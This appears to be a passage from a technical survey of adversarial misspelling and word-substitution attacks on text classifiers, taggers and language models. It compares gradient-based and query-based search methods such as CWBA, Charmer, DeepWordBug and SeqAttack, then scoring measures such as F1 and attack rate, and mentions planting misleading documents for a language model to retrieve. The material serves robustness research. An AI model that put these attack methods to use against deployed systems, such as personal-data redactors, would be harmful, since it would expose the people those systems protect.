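Models such as BERT create a more basic problem, because a misspelling can change the number of pieces in a word. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one piece, and "bosfon", which is three. The formula subtracts the original's vector from the misspelling's, but here the original has one vector and the misspelling has three. The letters don't have gradients of their own either.

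Michel and colleagues noted the difficulty and left it for later work. For their translation systems that used word pieces, they chose replacements among the existing pieces, joined the text back together and split it again. The second split may give the system different pieces from the ones the attack chose.

Liu and colleagues deal with the problem by splitting the correctly spelled word before changing it. Their attack, CWBA, uses the gradient to find the most sensitive words and cuts each into at least three pieces, with the first and last as long as possible. It then replaces only the middle. To search with gradients, it fills the middle position with a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights step by step. The search rewards wrong answers and penalises pieces that look different from the original or have a different length. Finally, the program picks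 a real piece from the mixture and checks whether the model's answer has changed.

They tested the attack on name-finding as well as classification, and describe it as the first full-access attack on tasks that label each word. The study by Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues appeared eight months earlier, so the claim to be first holds at most for transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

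Replacing a piece can also change a word more than a typing error would. In a later comparison, CWBA turned "charming" into "char640ing" and "journey" into "jo1657ney". A tester who wanted only one edit per word would have to discard most such results.

### Running the model on every candidate

One can also run the model on each candidate and compute the true loss instead of using any of these estimates. The table shows how much computation this would take for "Despite winning the Asian Games title two years ago" if only insertions are allowed. Two of its six eligible words have 307 candidates each, and the other four have 205 each.

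| Search | Runs of the tagger | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of misspellings | about 170 trillion | 0 |
| Greedy, every candidate | 1,440 | 6 |
| Greedy, best 50 estimates checked | 306 | 6 |
| Beam of ten, estimates only | at most 60 | at most 60 |
| Greedy, estimates only | 6 | 6 |

The estimate reduces the number of runs in a greedy search by a factor of 240. The search time falls by less, because computing a gradient usually takes longer than a run and the attacker still has to compute a vector for each candidate.

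The saving matters more in training than in a one-off test. The English test text has about 24,000 words that are long enough to edit. If each had 256 candidates, as "London" does, an exact greedy search would need about 6.2 million runs. A machine that tagged 1,000 sentences a second would finish in under two hours, which seems acceptable for a one-off test because it removes the error in the estimate. But a developer who wants fresh misspellings for each pass through the training text has to repeat the search every time, on more than four times as many words.

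*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack on classifiers that chooses edits by their exact loss, so it needs the model's scores but not its gradients. Charmer first inserts a space at each position in the text, one at a time, and records how the loss changes. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions, runs the model with every allowed character at each of them, and makes the edit with the highest loss. It repeats this process on the edited text until the classifier is wrong or the edits run out. The film reviews in one test had 214 positions on average, so keeping only 20 skips about nine-tenths of the candidates. Trying more than 20 positions raised the success rate only slightly.

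Charmer also measures damage by the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer minus the score of the correct one, instead of by the usual loss. The model's answer becomes wrong when this difference reaches zero, so the difference tracks the number of errors more closely than the loss does.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a gradient version. It takes a weighted average of the vectors of all the candidate texts, padding the shorter texts with zeros so that all have the same number of pieces. It then adjusts the weights to raise the loss and picks the candidate with the largest weight. The table compares the two versions on BERT models. Success is the share of attacked texts for which the model's answer became wrong.

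| Task | Success, gradient version | Success, exact version | Seconds, gradient version | Seconds, exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 86.94% | 98.51% | 8.15 | 8.74 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 99.05% | 100% | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| The same question, other data (RTE) | 72.64% | 97.01% | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 81.19% | 97.68% | 5.15 | 9.19 |
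| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.52% | 100% | 1.09 | 1.27 |

The exact version succeeded more often on every task. It took almost four times as long on RTE but hardly any longer on news topics. The gradient version differs from the formula in the tagging attack, because a blend of many texts is not a text anyone could type, so the gap may be a different size there. CWBA did worse than both on the film reviews, succeeding 72.92% of the time and taking about 34 seconds per text.

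### Combining the two

Many attackers now use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the first-order approximation "imperfect" and so runs the model on the 50 most promising replacements. In the worked example above, a shortlist of two would have contained the second and third candidates, and running the model on both would have shown that the third was worse. A shortlist can still miss a harmful candidate if the gradient estimate for it is low enough.

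Two papers from 2026 use the same approach to replace whole tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads). *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that plants misleading documents for a language model to find. The attack shortlists tokens by their estimated effect, keeps those that make the most natural text, and computes the exact loss for those it kept. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, also check a shortlist of 50, and they accept a replacement only if the loss actually rises. In all six models they tested (four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5), the chosen tokens disrupted the output more than random tokens in the same positions.

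That comparison isolates the effect of the choice, since both sides have the same number of changes in the same positions. The tagging study also isolates it, because its random and chosen misspellings are both insertions and fall on the same words. Chan and colleagues tested only random typing errors. They warn that such errors can alter how the text splits into tokens, which makes it hard to compare the model's internal state before and after.

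For typing errors in current language models, it is safer to use the gradient only to choose which word to misspell, and to choose the misspelling by comparing exact losses. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) does this. Its attack uses the gradient to rank the words in a question, samples typing errors for the top ones, and runs the model on each altered question to find the one that makes a chosen answer most likely. The ranking needs only the original words, so it doesn't matter how many pieces a misspelling has. Attacks with full access can also work without gradients. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, ranked words by the model's internal attention scores.

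Any of these searches can miss a damaging misspelling, so a good score against them does not guarantee that none exists. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) defines such a guarantee for a classifier as the correct class keeping the highest score for every text within *k* insertions, deletions and replacements of the original. A tagger would have to meet this condition for each of its tags. In the Asian Games sentence, where the test misspells six words at once, *k* would have to be at least six.

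## Choosing misspellings from the model's outputs, or with no access

Many taggers run on somebody else's server. An attacker can send such a tagger text and read its output but can't compute a gradient, and some attackers can't even send it text. Both kinds of attacker can still choose misspellings in several ways, which differ mainly in how often they run the tagger. Each run is called a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may use on one text.

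### Random misspellings

Random selection needs only the rules for which misspellings are allowed, so the tester runs the tagger just once per sentence, to score the result. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues drew one random misspelling for every eligible word. Other testers choose individual characters at random instead. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tests models that read scanned documents, replaces characters at a rate of 10%. It allows no insertions or deletions, so that every token keeps its position.

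Replacing each letter with a fixed probability spreads the errors differently from putting one random misspelling in each word. If each letter has a 10% chance of being replaced, 53% of six-letter words stay intact and 11% get two or more wrong letters. For twelve-letter words, the figures are 28% and 34%. A score at "10% noise" is therefore not comparable with a score on one random misspelling per word, although neither method uses the model to choose the errors.

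### Misspellings carried over from a substitute model

An attacker who can't run the target freely can attack a substitute model that does the same job, using gradients or any other method, and then send the misspelled text to the target. The attacker needs text to train the substitute. If labelled text is already available, as it is for names in English news, the attacker can choose the misspellings without querying the target.

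Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether misspellings chosen for one classifier also fool another in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). They used four LSTM classifiers, which read in one direction or both and started from random or GloVe word vectors. Misspellings chosen for one classifier typically lowered another's accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. These conditions favoured transfer, because all four classifiers look up whole words and so treat most misspellings as the same unknown word. There is less reason to expect a misspelling chosen because BERT splits it badly to fool a tagger that reads letters.

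An attacker without labelled text can query the target model for labels and use them to train a substitute model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, using 50 of the texts they wanted to attack. Some of their targets were large language models, which may answer with a label that isn't on the list, so they trained the substitute to predict clusters instead. They made the clusters by turning each text and its label into a vector and grouping the vectors. They then altered texts to move the substitute's prediction towards the cluster furthest in meaning from the original. With one query per text, the highest success rate was 50.81%.

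A tagger has a fixed list of tags, so the clustering would be unnecessary. It also returns a tag for every word, so 50 sentences of average length from CoNLL-2003 would provide about 680 tags. That is very little for training a tagger from scratch, but it might be enough to adapt a pretrained one.

If misspellings chosen on a substitute model do little harm to the target, this is weak evidence that the target is robust, because the search never used the target and may have found only the substitute's weaknesses.

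### Searching with tags alone

Suppose one in ten misspellings of a name makes the tagger miss it. A single randomly chosen misspelling then succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can query the tagger with up to ten independently chosen misspellings and see the resulting tags succeeds about 65% of the time.

An attacker who sees only the tags still learns more than one who sees a classifier's single answer, because they can count the wrong tags and keep any misspelling that adds another. This count is closer to the final score than the loss is. But it doesn't show when a misspelling makes an error more likely without causing one. If one misspelling lowers the probability of the correct tag from 0.95 to 0.90 and another lowers it to 0.55, the tag stays correct in both cases, so the attacker has no reason to prefer the second.

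Some attacks on classifiers avoid this problem by starting from a text that the classifier already gets wrong. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with random synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. It then makes further swaps and puts original words back, looking for a text close to the original that the classifier still gets wrong. The table compares attacks that start this way with TextFooler, which uses the classifier's probabilities. The target was a BERT model that classified film reviews averaging 20 words.

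| Query budget | Success, answers only | Success, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.66% | 13.69% |
| 100 | 93.57% | 51.87% |
| 150 | 94.61% | 73.24% |

The attacks with less information probably succeeded more often because TextFooler uses many of its limited queries to rank the words by importance, while the other attacks begin by changing many words at once. The other attacks also made larger changes. At 50 queries, TextFooler's successful texts had 11% of their words replaced, compared with 14% for LBA and 22% to 31% for the other answer-only attacks. This drawback doesn't matter in a tagging test that misspells every eligible word anyway, and an attacker could start from a fully misspelled sentence.

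Not all of these successes expose a fault in the classifier. Ten volunteers labelled samples of LBA's altered reviews, and their answers matched the original label for only 70.4% of the short reviews, compared with 90.6% of a set of longer ones.

With 50 queries, the same kind of attack also changed the answer of GPT-4o, a large language model, on 71.68% of the short reviews.

The best search method can depend heavily on the target. *OASIS* compares seven answer-only attacks on the language model Qwen2.5, each with a budget of 1,000 queries. When the model classified film reviews without fine-tuning, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.2% of them and HQAAttack on 18.5%. After fine-tuning, LimeAttack succeeded on 22.9% and HQAAttack on 37.5%. A tester who ran only one of these attacks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether fine-tuning helped.

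Running three attacks in sequence within the same budget raised the success rate to 48.7% before fine-tuning and 42.0% after it. The three strongest attacks did not make the best sequence, because strong attacks tended to succeed on the same texts.

These attacks all replace words in texts for classifiers. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, attacked a part-of-speech tagger using only its tags, but they rewrote whole sentences. They trained a text generator by trial and error, rewarding it for sentences that the target tagged differently from two other taggers. If A is the target's output and B and C are those of the other taggers, this part of the reward is

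$$s=-f(A,B)-f(A,C)+f(B,C)$$

The signs make sense if *f* measures how closely two outputs agree, because the reward is then highest when B and C agree with each other but not with A. The generator was also rewarded for writing fluent sentences and for keeping the meaning. Training it takes many queries, but afterwards it can produce new sentences without running the target.

One of its sentences was "But stocks went falling", from "Stocks kept falling". The target tagged "But" as a proper noun.

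Han and colleagues needed the two extra taggers because a rewritten sentence has no known correct tags. When they treated the tags both taggers agreed on as correct, the target made at least one mistake in 89.0% of the generated sentences. When people checked a sample of 50 sentences, they found that the target had made a mistake in only 52%. A misspelling test mostly avoids this problem because it keeps the original tags.

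### Scoring words with probabilities

An attacker who sees probabilities can measure how much each word matters before misspelling anything. DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original text and record the probability of its answer.
2. Score each word by how much it contributes to that probability.
3. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
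4. Misspell the words in that order until the edits reach a set limit.

The simplest way to score a word is to replace it with the symbol for an unknown word and see how far the probability *F* falls:

$$\mathrm{score}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,x_n)$$

Gao and colleagues call this the Replace-1 score. Two other scores compare shortened versions of the text. The table shows all three scores for "favorite" in their example "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", calculated from invented probabilities.

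| Score | Text with the word | Text without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | Whole sentence: 0.95 | "favorite" replaced by "unknown": 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Head | "This is definitely my favorite": 0.90 | "This is definitely my": 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Tail | "favorite restaurant": 0.88 | "restaurant": 0.55 | 0.33 |

A combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score. With a weight of 1, "favorite" would get 0.63.

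Using the Replace-1 score to choose which of *n* words to misspell takes *n* + 1 queries, or seven for this sentence. The misspelling step takes none, because DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters at random without checking the effect.

Gao and colleagues compared choosing words by these scores with choosing them at random and with choosing those with the largest gradients. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that each method removed, averaged over eight sets of texts, with a limit of 30 edits. For the character network, the attack scored and replaced single characters instead of words.

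| How the attack chose what to edit | Whole-word LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Largest gradient | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Head score | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Tail score | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined score | 64.38% | 30.35% |

Most of the output-based scores did much better than the gradient, even though the gradient requires full access to the model. This is probably because a gradient describes the effect of small changes to a word's vector, while a misspelling makes the whole-word model jump to the vector for "unknown". The Replace-1 score measures the effect of that jump directly. This comparison used the gradient only to pick words, so it doesn't show how well a gradient ranks the misspellings of a given word.

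The exact sizes of the gaps deserve some caution. The news stories in one set averaged about 41 words, so 30 edits should reach most of the words however the attack ranks them. Yet random choice lowered the LSTM's accuracy on them only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while the tail score lowered it to 21.3%. The paper doesn't explain why misspelling so many random words had so little effect. The gradient method's reported accuracy on the same stories, 48.5%, doesn't fit its reported decrease of 10.13%. If the accuracy is right, the method's average decrease for the LSTM should be about 21% instead of 16.46%, which is still well behind.

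### Ranking words without queries

An attacker can also rank the words from ordinary labelled text, before running the target at all. Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, did this for film reviews by comparing how often each word appears in positive and negative ones:

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\log\frac{(f_{\mathrm{pos}}+1)/(N_{\mathrm{pos}}+V)}{(f_{\mathrm{neg}}+1)/(N_{\mathrm{neg}}+V)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in reviews of each kind, *N* is the total number of words in those reviews, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the totals are equal and "superb" appears 99 times in positive reviews and 9 times in negative ones, its score is log(100/10), or about 2.3. To attack a positive review, the program starts with the highest-scoring words. It tries up to four random misspellings of each word, keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and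 moves to the next word until the classifier's answer changes.

The table compares this attack on a BERT model with an exhaustive search for a single damaging edit, the method of Pruthi and colleagues.

| Attack | Misspellings allowed | Average queries | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | One character in the text | 1,574 | 89.6% | 66.8% |
| Word scores | One character in the text | 133 | 88% | 72.6% |
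| Word scores | One in each of up to 40 words | 83 | 88% | 26.6% |

When both methods could change only one character, using the word scores took about a twelfth of the queries and did somewhat less damage. The much larger drop in the last row came from allowing more misspellings. That attack took fewer queries because it stops as soon as it succeeds.

For a tagger, the equivalent would be a list of words that often appear beside names, such as "Mr" or "said". The list would be useful only in a test that limits how many words can be misspelled.

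### A goal function for taggers

DeepWordBug needs a single number to push up or down, but a tagger returns a set of probabilities for every word. SeqAttack, the toolkit by Simoncini and Spanakis, combines them into one number, the goal function, which the attack tries to raise. It gives each word a value $g_i$, adds up the values, and divides by *E*, the number of words that belong to names:

$$G=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i$$

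$$g_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the correct tag is O}\\1-p_i & \text{if the word is in a name and its tag is correct}\\1 & \text{if the word is in a name and its tag is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the tagger gives to the correct tag. Suppose a sentence has three name words. The tagger gets two of them right, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third wrong. The goal function is then

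$$G=\frac{(1-0.9)+(1-0.6)+1}{3}=\frac{0.1+0.4+1}{3}=0.5$$

A misspelling that lowers 0.6 to 0.5 without changing the tag raises *G* to 0.53, and one that makes the tag wrong raises it to 0.7. *G* increases with progress towards an error, which a count of wrong tags doesn't, but it increases more when the tag becomes wrong. Unlike the loss, it doesn't increase further when a wrong tag becomes more probable.

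Words outside names always count as zero, even if the tagger labels one of them as a name. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by writing that the CoNLL-2003 measures are based only on the true names, but wrongly labelling other words as names also lowers precision and therefore F1. An attack that also looked for these errors might lower F1 further.

The ordinary goal function counts any wrong tag on a name word as a full error, including a change from B-ORG to I-ORG. In one example, changing two numbers elsewhere in the text made the tagger switch the football club Caen from B-ORG to I-ORG. The tagger still labelled Caen as an organisation, so the attack hardly succeeded. A strict version of the function gives no score for such switches. If the wrong tag in the worked example were only a switch of this kind, the strict score would be (0.1 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.17.

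### Misspelling names or the words around them

Simoncini and Spanakis used the strict version to attack a BERT-base model they trained on CoNLL-2003. They chose 256 test sentences on which the model made few or no mistakes, which explains its high starting F1 of 98. Each attack could use up to 512 queries and two minutes per sentence. The attack rate in the table is the share of sentences in which the attack caused an error on a name.

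| Version of DeepWordBug | May edit names | Limit on edit distance | F1 after the attack | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, limit 5 | Yes | 5 | 49 | 78% |
| II, limit 5 | No | 5 | 89 | 27% |
| II, limit 30 | No | 30 | 87 | 30% |

Barring the attack from changing names reduced the attack rate by 51 percentage points, or about 130 sentences. Raising the edit limit from 5 to 30 then increased the rate by only three points, or about eight sentences. Being able to change the words in names therefore mattered far more than the edit limit. Simoncini and Spanakis did not try the higher limit with names included, but it could have added at most 22 points, because the attack rate was already 78% at the lower limit.

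The version that edits names is the relevant one for removing names from medical records, because a typing error can fall on a surname as easily as on any other word. The version that leaves names alone measures how much the tagger depends on context. Misspelling only the other words still caused a mistake on a correctly spelled name in more than a quarter of the sentences.

When the attacks could not change names, replacing words did more harm than misspelling them. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from a language model, had an attack rate of 44%. It changed 22% of the words in the sentences where it succeeded, close to the 18% and 21% for the two misspelling attacks.

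The same difference in access complicates a later comparison. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used gradients to choose which words to replace, and reached an attack rate of 54% on CoNLL-2003 with at most three replacements. They compared this with 44% for BERT-Attack, which also changed 22% of the words. But their method can replace names with other names of the same kind, which SeqAttack's version of BERT-Attack can't do. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from replacing names rather than from using gradients. Their table also omits the version of DeepWordBug that edits names, which had an attack rate of 78%, higher than any of theirs.

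### How much full access adds

An attacker who sees probabilities and knows the correct tags can test every candidate without a gradient. The attacker can usually work out the tags by reading the sentence. If the tagger returns the probability of a whole tag sequence, the attacker can compute the same loss that the full-access attack uses. If it returns a separate probability for each word, the attacker can use SeqAttack's goal function.

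In the earlier sentence about the Asian Games, trying every insertion for each of the six eligible words in turn would take 1,434 queries, while a full-access attack that relies on its estimates needs only six runs and their gradients. Much of the advantage of full access is therefore that it needs fewer queries.

This kind of search is still possible with fewer queries. SeqAttack's limit of 512 queries would be enough to test 85 random candidates for each of the six words. "Despite" has 307 candidates, so a sample of 85 would include the most harmful one only 28% of the time, but it would include at least one of the fifteen most harmful more than 99% of the time. The attacker therefore loses little by sampling, unless a single candidate is far more harmful than the rest.

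A tester who owns the tagger needs only computing time to run queries. An outsider may have to pay for each one, and Guo and colleagues point out that sending many similar texts can expose an attacker. Limiting queries could therefore give a service some protection, but only if the limit were very low. In one setting, Jezabek and Singh allowed at most 20 queries per review, one for each misspelled word, and BERT's accuracy still fell from 88% to about 60%.

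## Scoring a labeller on misspelled text

Different scoring methods can rank the same two taggers differently on misspelled text, and some methods leave out whole kinds of error.

### Three versions of the test text

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues score every tagger on the original text, a copy with random misspellings and a copy with misspellings from the full-access attack. The drop in score from the original to the random copy measures the harm of misspelling in general, and any further drop on the attacked copy measures the effect of choosing the misspellings. The score on the original is mainly used to check whether a defence makes a tagger worse on clean text.

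The attack picks new misspellings for each tagger, so a low score on the attacked copy can mean that the tagger is weak or that the search worked well. The random copy doesn't depend on the tagger, so a tester can make it once and reuse it for every tagger. If each tagger gets a different random copy, chance differences between the copies add to the differences between the taggers' scores.

### Exact match

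For names and chunks, the study counts an answer as correct only if it matches the whole span and its type. The CoNLL-2003 competition used the same rule. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder define precision as the percentage of the names the system found that are correct, and recall as the percentage of the names in the text that the system found. If the tagger returns *p* names, the text contains *t*, and *c* of the tagger's names are correct, then

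$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2c}{p+t}$$

The invented sentence "Ekeus left the Bank of Engqland for Baghdad" has eight words and three names. The tagger gets Ekeus and Baghdad right. The table shows the score, multiplied by 100, for each of three possible answers for the bank.

| Answer for "Bank of Engqland" | Wrong words | Names returned | F1 |
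|---|---|---|---|
| No name at all | 3 | 2 | 80.0 |
| "Bank of" is an organisation | 1 | 3 | 66.7 |
| "Bank" is an organisation, "Engqland" a location | 2 | 4 | 57.1 |

In the second row, one mislabelled word out of eight makes a three-word name count as wrong and lowers the score by a third. Missing the name altogether would lower the score less, because a partly correct name counts both as a missed name and as a false one.

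This rule penalizes long names most. The full-access attack made the study's undefended tagger mislabel 44.69% of the edited words in people's names. If errors were independent across words, the tagger would label a name of two edited words correctly only 31% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

Part-of-speech tags cover single words, so the study computes F1 by word. Every word has one correct tag and gets one predicted tag, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of words tagged correctly. An F1 of 80 therefore means that 80% of words were tagged correctly, which is not what it means in name-finding. About 82% of the words and punctuation marks in the English test text are not part of names, so a model that labelled nothing as a name would get that share right but have an F1 of zero.

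### Looser matching

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a test of programs that black out private information, reports that exact matching is still the usual way to score name-finders. Other scoring methods can give very different results. *NERdME* (2026), a collection of software documentation with labelled names, reports both an exact score and one that accepts any overlap. For conference names, the best score among language models without task-specific training was 77.38 with overlap and 47.63 with exact matching. A tester who compares a loose score on misspelled text with somebody else's exact score on clean text could therefore miss most of the drop caused by the misspellings.

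Neither rule works very well for removing names from records. Overlap is too loose, because it would count hiding "Bank of" and leaving "Engqland" as a success. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) use overlap to test detectors of personal data and call the result an optimistic upper bound for redaction. Brynjólfsson and colleagues instead credit a program for the part of each sensitive item it hides and penalise it for hiding harmless text. In the simplest case, a program that hides eight of ten sensitive items and two harmless words scores 8/(10 + 2), or 0.67.

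Language models that write out the names they find may correct the spelling. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if its letters match the reference exactly. That rule would mark a model wrong for returning "England" where the text has "Engqland", although it found the right name.

*NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), which used language models on historical texts, ran into such corrections and located the names with an approximate search that allowed one error for every five characters of the model's answer. This limit would match "England" to "Engqland" but not "Iraq" to "Irzaq", because it allows no errors in a four-letter answer. The main study's rules allow edits to four-letter words, so a tester would need a looser limit for short names.

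### Attack rate

The attack rate that Simoncini and Spanakis use counts sentences with an error on a name, and it can rank taggers in the opposite order from F1. Suppose two taggers label the same ten sentences, each containing five names, and their only errors are missed names.

| Tagger | Effect of the attack | Attack rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses one name in each of eight sentences | 80% | 91.3 |
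| B | Misses all five names in each of four sentences | 40% | 75.0 |

Tagger B's attack rate is half of Tagger A's, but B misses 20 names while A misses eight. The attack rate is the better measure if a single leaked name makes a whole document unsafe to share. F1 better reflects how much of the output is usable.

The two measures also diverged in a real test. Simoncini and Spanakis trained a BERT model on a third of the CoNLL-2003 data, then trained it again with 500 attacked sentences added. Under the same attack, its F1 rose from 51 to 72, but the attack rate only fell from 89% to 84%. Judged by the attack rate alone, the extra training would seem to have hardly helped.

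Part of this gap may come from the labels. The attack in this comparison counted a switch from B-ORG to I-ORG as an error. If the labelling scheme requires every name to start with a B tag, an I tag straight after an O is invalid. *DeformAr* (2025), a work on evaluating name-finders, explains that scoring programs repair invalid sequences in different ways. A program that treats the stray I-ORG as the start of a name would count the name as correct, so the attack would succeed without lowering F1.

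Simoncini and Spanakis also report what share of the names in a sentence the attack caused the tagger to mislabel, how many words it changed, how close the meaning stayed to the original, and how many grammar errors it added. They average these figures over successful attacks only, so the figures exclude sentences where the attack failed.

Another option is to report the drop in F1 instead of F1 itself. Zafar and Nowaczyk define the robustness gap as F1 on clean text minus F1 on messy text. Of the three detectors they tested, the language model Qwen2.5-3B had the largest gap, falling from 0.921 to 0.848. Presidio, which relies partly on fixed patterns, had the smallest, falling from 0.818 to 0.762. Qwen was still the most accurate of the three on messy text, so choosing the detector with the smallest gap would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

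### Names that aren't there

SeqAttack's attack rate, like its goal function, ignores ordinary words that the tagger mistakes for names. In the main study, the undefended tagger mislabelled 20.14% of the 17,501 edited words outside names under the full-access attack, or about 3,500 words. Each of these errors tagged an ordinary word as part of a name. The tagger also made about 3,800 errors on edited words inside names, so a score that ignored the first kind of error would have missed nearly half of the errors on edited words.

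SeqAttack's results show the same thing. After BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words, the model had a recall of 88%. The 72% in the column headed "Acc" must be precision, because combining it with the recall gives the reported F1 of 79. For every 100 true names, the model returned about 122, of which 34 were wrong. It failed on only 12 of the true names, so most of the 34 were probably text that wasn't a name at all.

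Brynjólfsson and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2025 score that measures the proportion of sensitive words a program masks. A program could get a perfect score by masking the entire document. When the aim is privacy, marking an ordinary word as a name does less harm than missing a real name, but it makes the document less useful, so it is better to report precision and recall separately than to drop either.

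### Test sets with the hard sentences removed

Simoncini and Spanakis attacked only sentences in which the tagger got at most 10% of the names wrong, so in a sentence with fewer than ten names it had to get every name right. Such a filter makes sense because an attack doesn't cause the mistakes that the tagger already makes. But the filter also removes the sentences on which the tagger does worst, so both the starting score and the score after the attack are probably higher than they would be on the full test set.

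The attack rate can also mislead in comparisons. Suppose tagger C gets 800 of 1,000 sentences right and an attack breaks 40% of those, while tagger D gets 900 right and the attack breaks 45%. D has the higher attack rate, but it still gets 495 sentences right after the attack, and C gets 480. Reporting the number still correct out of all 1,000 avoids the problem.

The choice of attack can also change which test cases are counted. *PiMRef* (2025), a system for detecting phishing emails, reports a different recognition rate on unaltered text for each attack, because it counts only the cases where that attack was possible. When these initial rates differ, the final scores for two attacks are not directly comparable.

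### Errors on words nobody edited

A tagger labels every word, so a tester can separate errors on the misspelled words from errors on their neighbours. A classifier gives one label to the whole text, and if a misspelling changes that label, the tester can't tell from it which word the classifier got wrong. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues give this difference as a reason for studying taggers.

As the breakdown by edit type showed, the undefended tagger mislabelled 25.04% of the unedited words inside names, but only 2.53% of unedited words in English part-of-speech tagging. (The study's running text gives 3.30% for English, but its table assigns that figure to Thai.) These percentages cover very different sets of words. Only 879 unedited words lie inside names, so 25.04% is about 220 errors. The part-of-speech figure covers about 21,600 unedited words and punctuation marks, many of them easy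 to label, such as commas, and 2.53% of those is about 550 errors. The name figure also leaves out the short words outside names, some of which the tagger may have wrongly labelled as parts of names.

The study gives no error rate for the same short words in clean text, so it's unclear how much of the undefended tagger's 25.04% error rate comes from nearby misspellings. A second tagger of the same design, trained on misspelled text, scored almost the same on clean text but mislabelled only 11.38% of the unedited words in names. If the two taggers are about equally good at labelling these words in clean text, nearby misspellings account for more than half of the undefended tagger's errors on them.

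### Which tags break

The error rate on edited words varies widely between tags. For each task, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues list the five tags with the most edited words. The table compares the most common of these tags with the one that had the highest error rate under the full-access attack. All figures are percentages of the edited words and come from the undefended tagger.

| Task | Commonest tag | Clean | Attacked | Worst tag | Clean | Attacked |
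|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | O (no name) | 1.32 | 20.14 | Location | 7.94 | 73.87 |
| Chunks, English | Noun phrase | 1.47 | 2.63 | Prepositional phrase | 4.56 | 98.49 |
| Parts of speech, English | Proper noun | 4.24 | 9.40 | Adjective | 16.55 | 66.52 |
| Parts of speech, Thai | Common noun | 3.55 | 17.55 | Stative verb | 15.91 | 86.21 |
| Parts of speech, German | Noun | 0.77 | 24.38 | Adverb | 2.33 | 83.02 |

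A high error rate doesn't always mean many errors. Most prepositions are too short to edit, so their 98.49% error rate amounts to only about 890 mislabelled words, while the 67.76% rate for verb phrases amounts to about 2,650.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues conclude that misspellings most easily disrupt tags that cover few distinct words. English has few prepositions, so a tagger can memorise them, but "Dhespite" doesn't match any memorised word. Nouns are too numerous to memorise, so the tagger must rely on other evidence. The results for prepositional phrases and German adverbs fit this explanation well.

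Other results fit less well. The study describes number words as a small vocabulary, but only 23.59% of edited numbers got a wrong tag, compared with 51.16% of singular nouns and 66.52% of adjectives, which are far more varied. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the numbers are presumably written in digits, and an edited number like "19q96" still resembles a number. In Thai, stative verbs did slightly worse than subordinating conjunctions (83.20%), although a language normally has fewer conjunctions than verbs.

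A simpler explanation is that the tagger falls back on a common tag when it doesn't recognise a word. In all five tasks, the most common tag had the lowest error rate of the five listed. Noun phrases make up 60.9% of the words in the chunking data, and a tagger that labelled every unfamiliar word a noun phrase would get all the noun phrases right and all the prepositional phrases wrong. The actual error rates are close to that, at 2.63% for noun phrases and 98.49% for prepositional phrases. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also mention this bias but don't weigh it against vocabulary size.

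Results also depend on which clues to a word's tag survive the misspelling. Inserting a letter leaves the final *s* of a plural in place, which the paper suggests is why plural nouns (32.99%) did better than singular ones. It also leaves the initial capital of a proper noun intact.

Tags with large vocabularies also tend to be common, so error rates alone can't separate these explanations. Counting how often the tagger chose each wrong tag would help. If it labelled nearly all the misspelled prepositions as noun phrases, the fallback explanation would be more plausible.

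### Differences that could be luck

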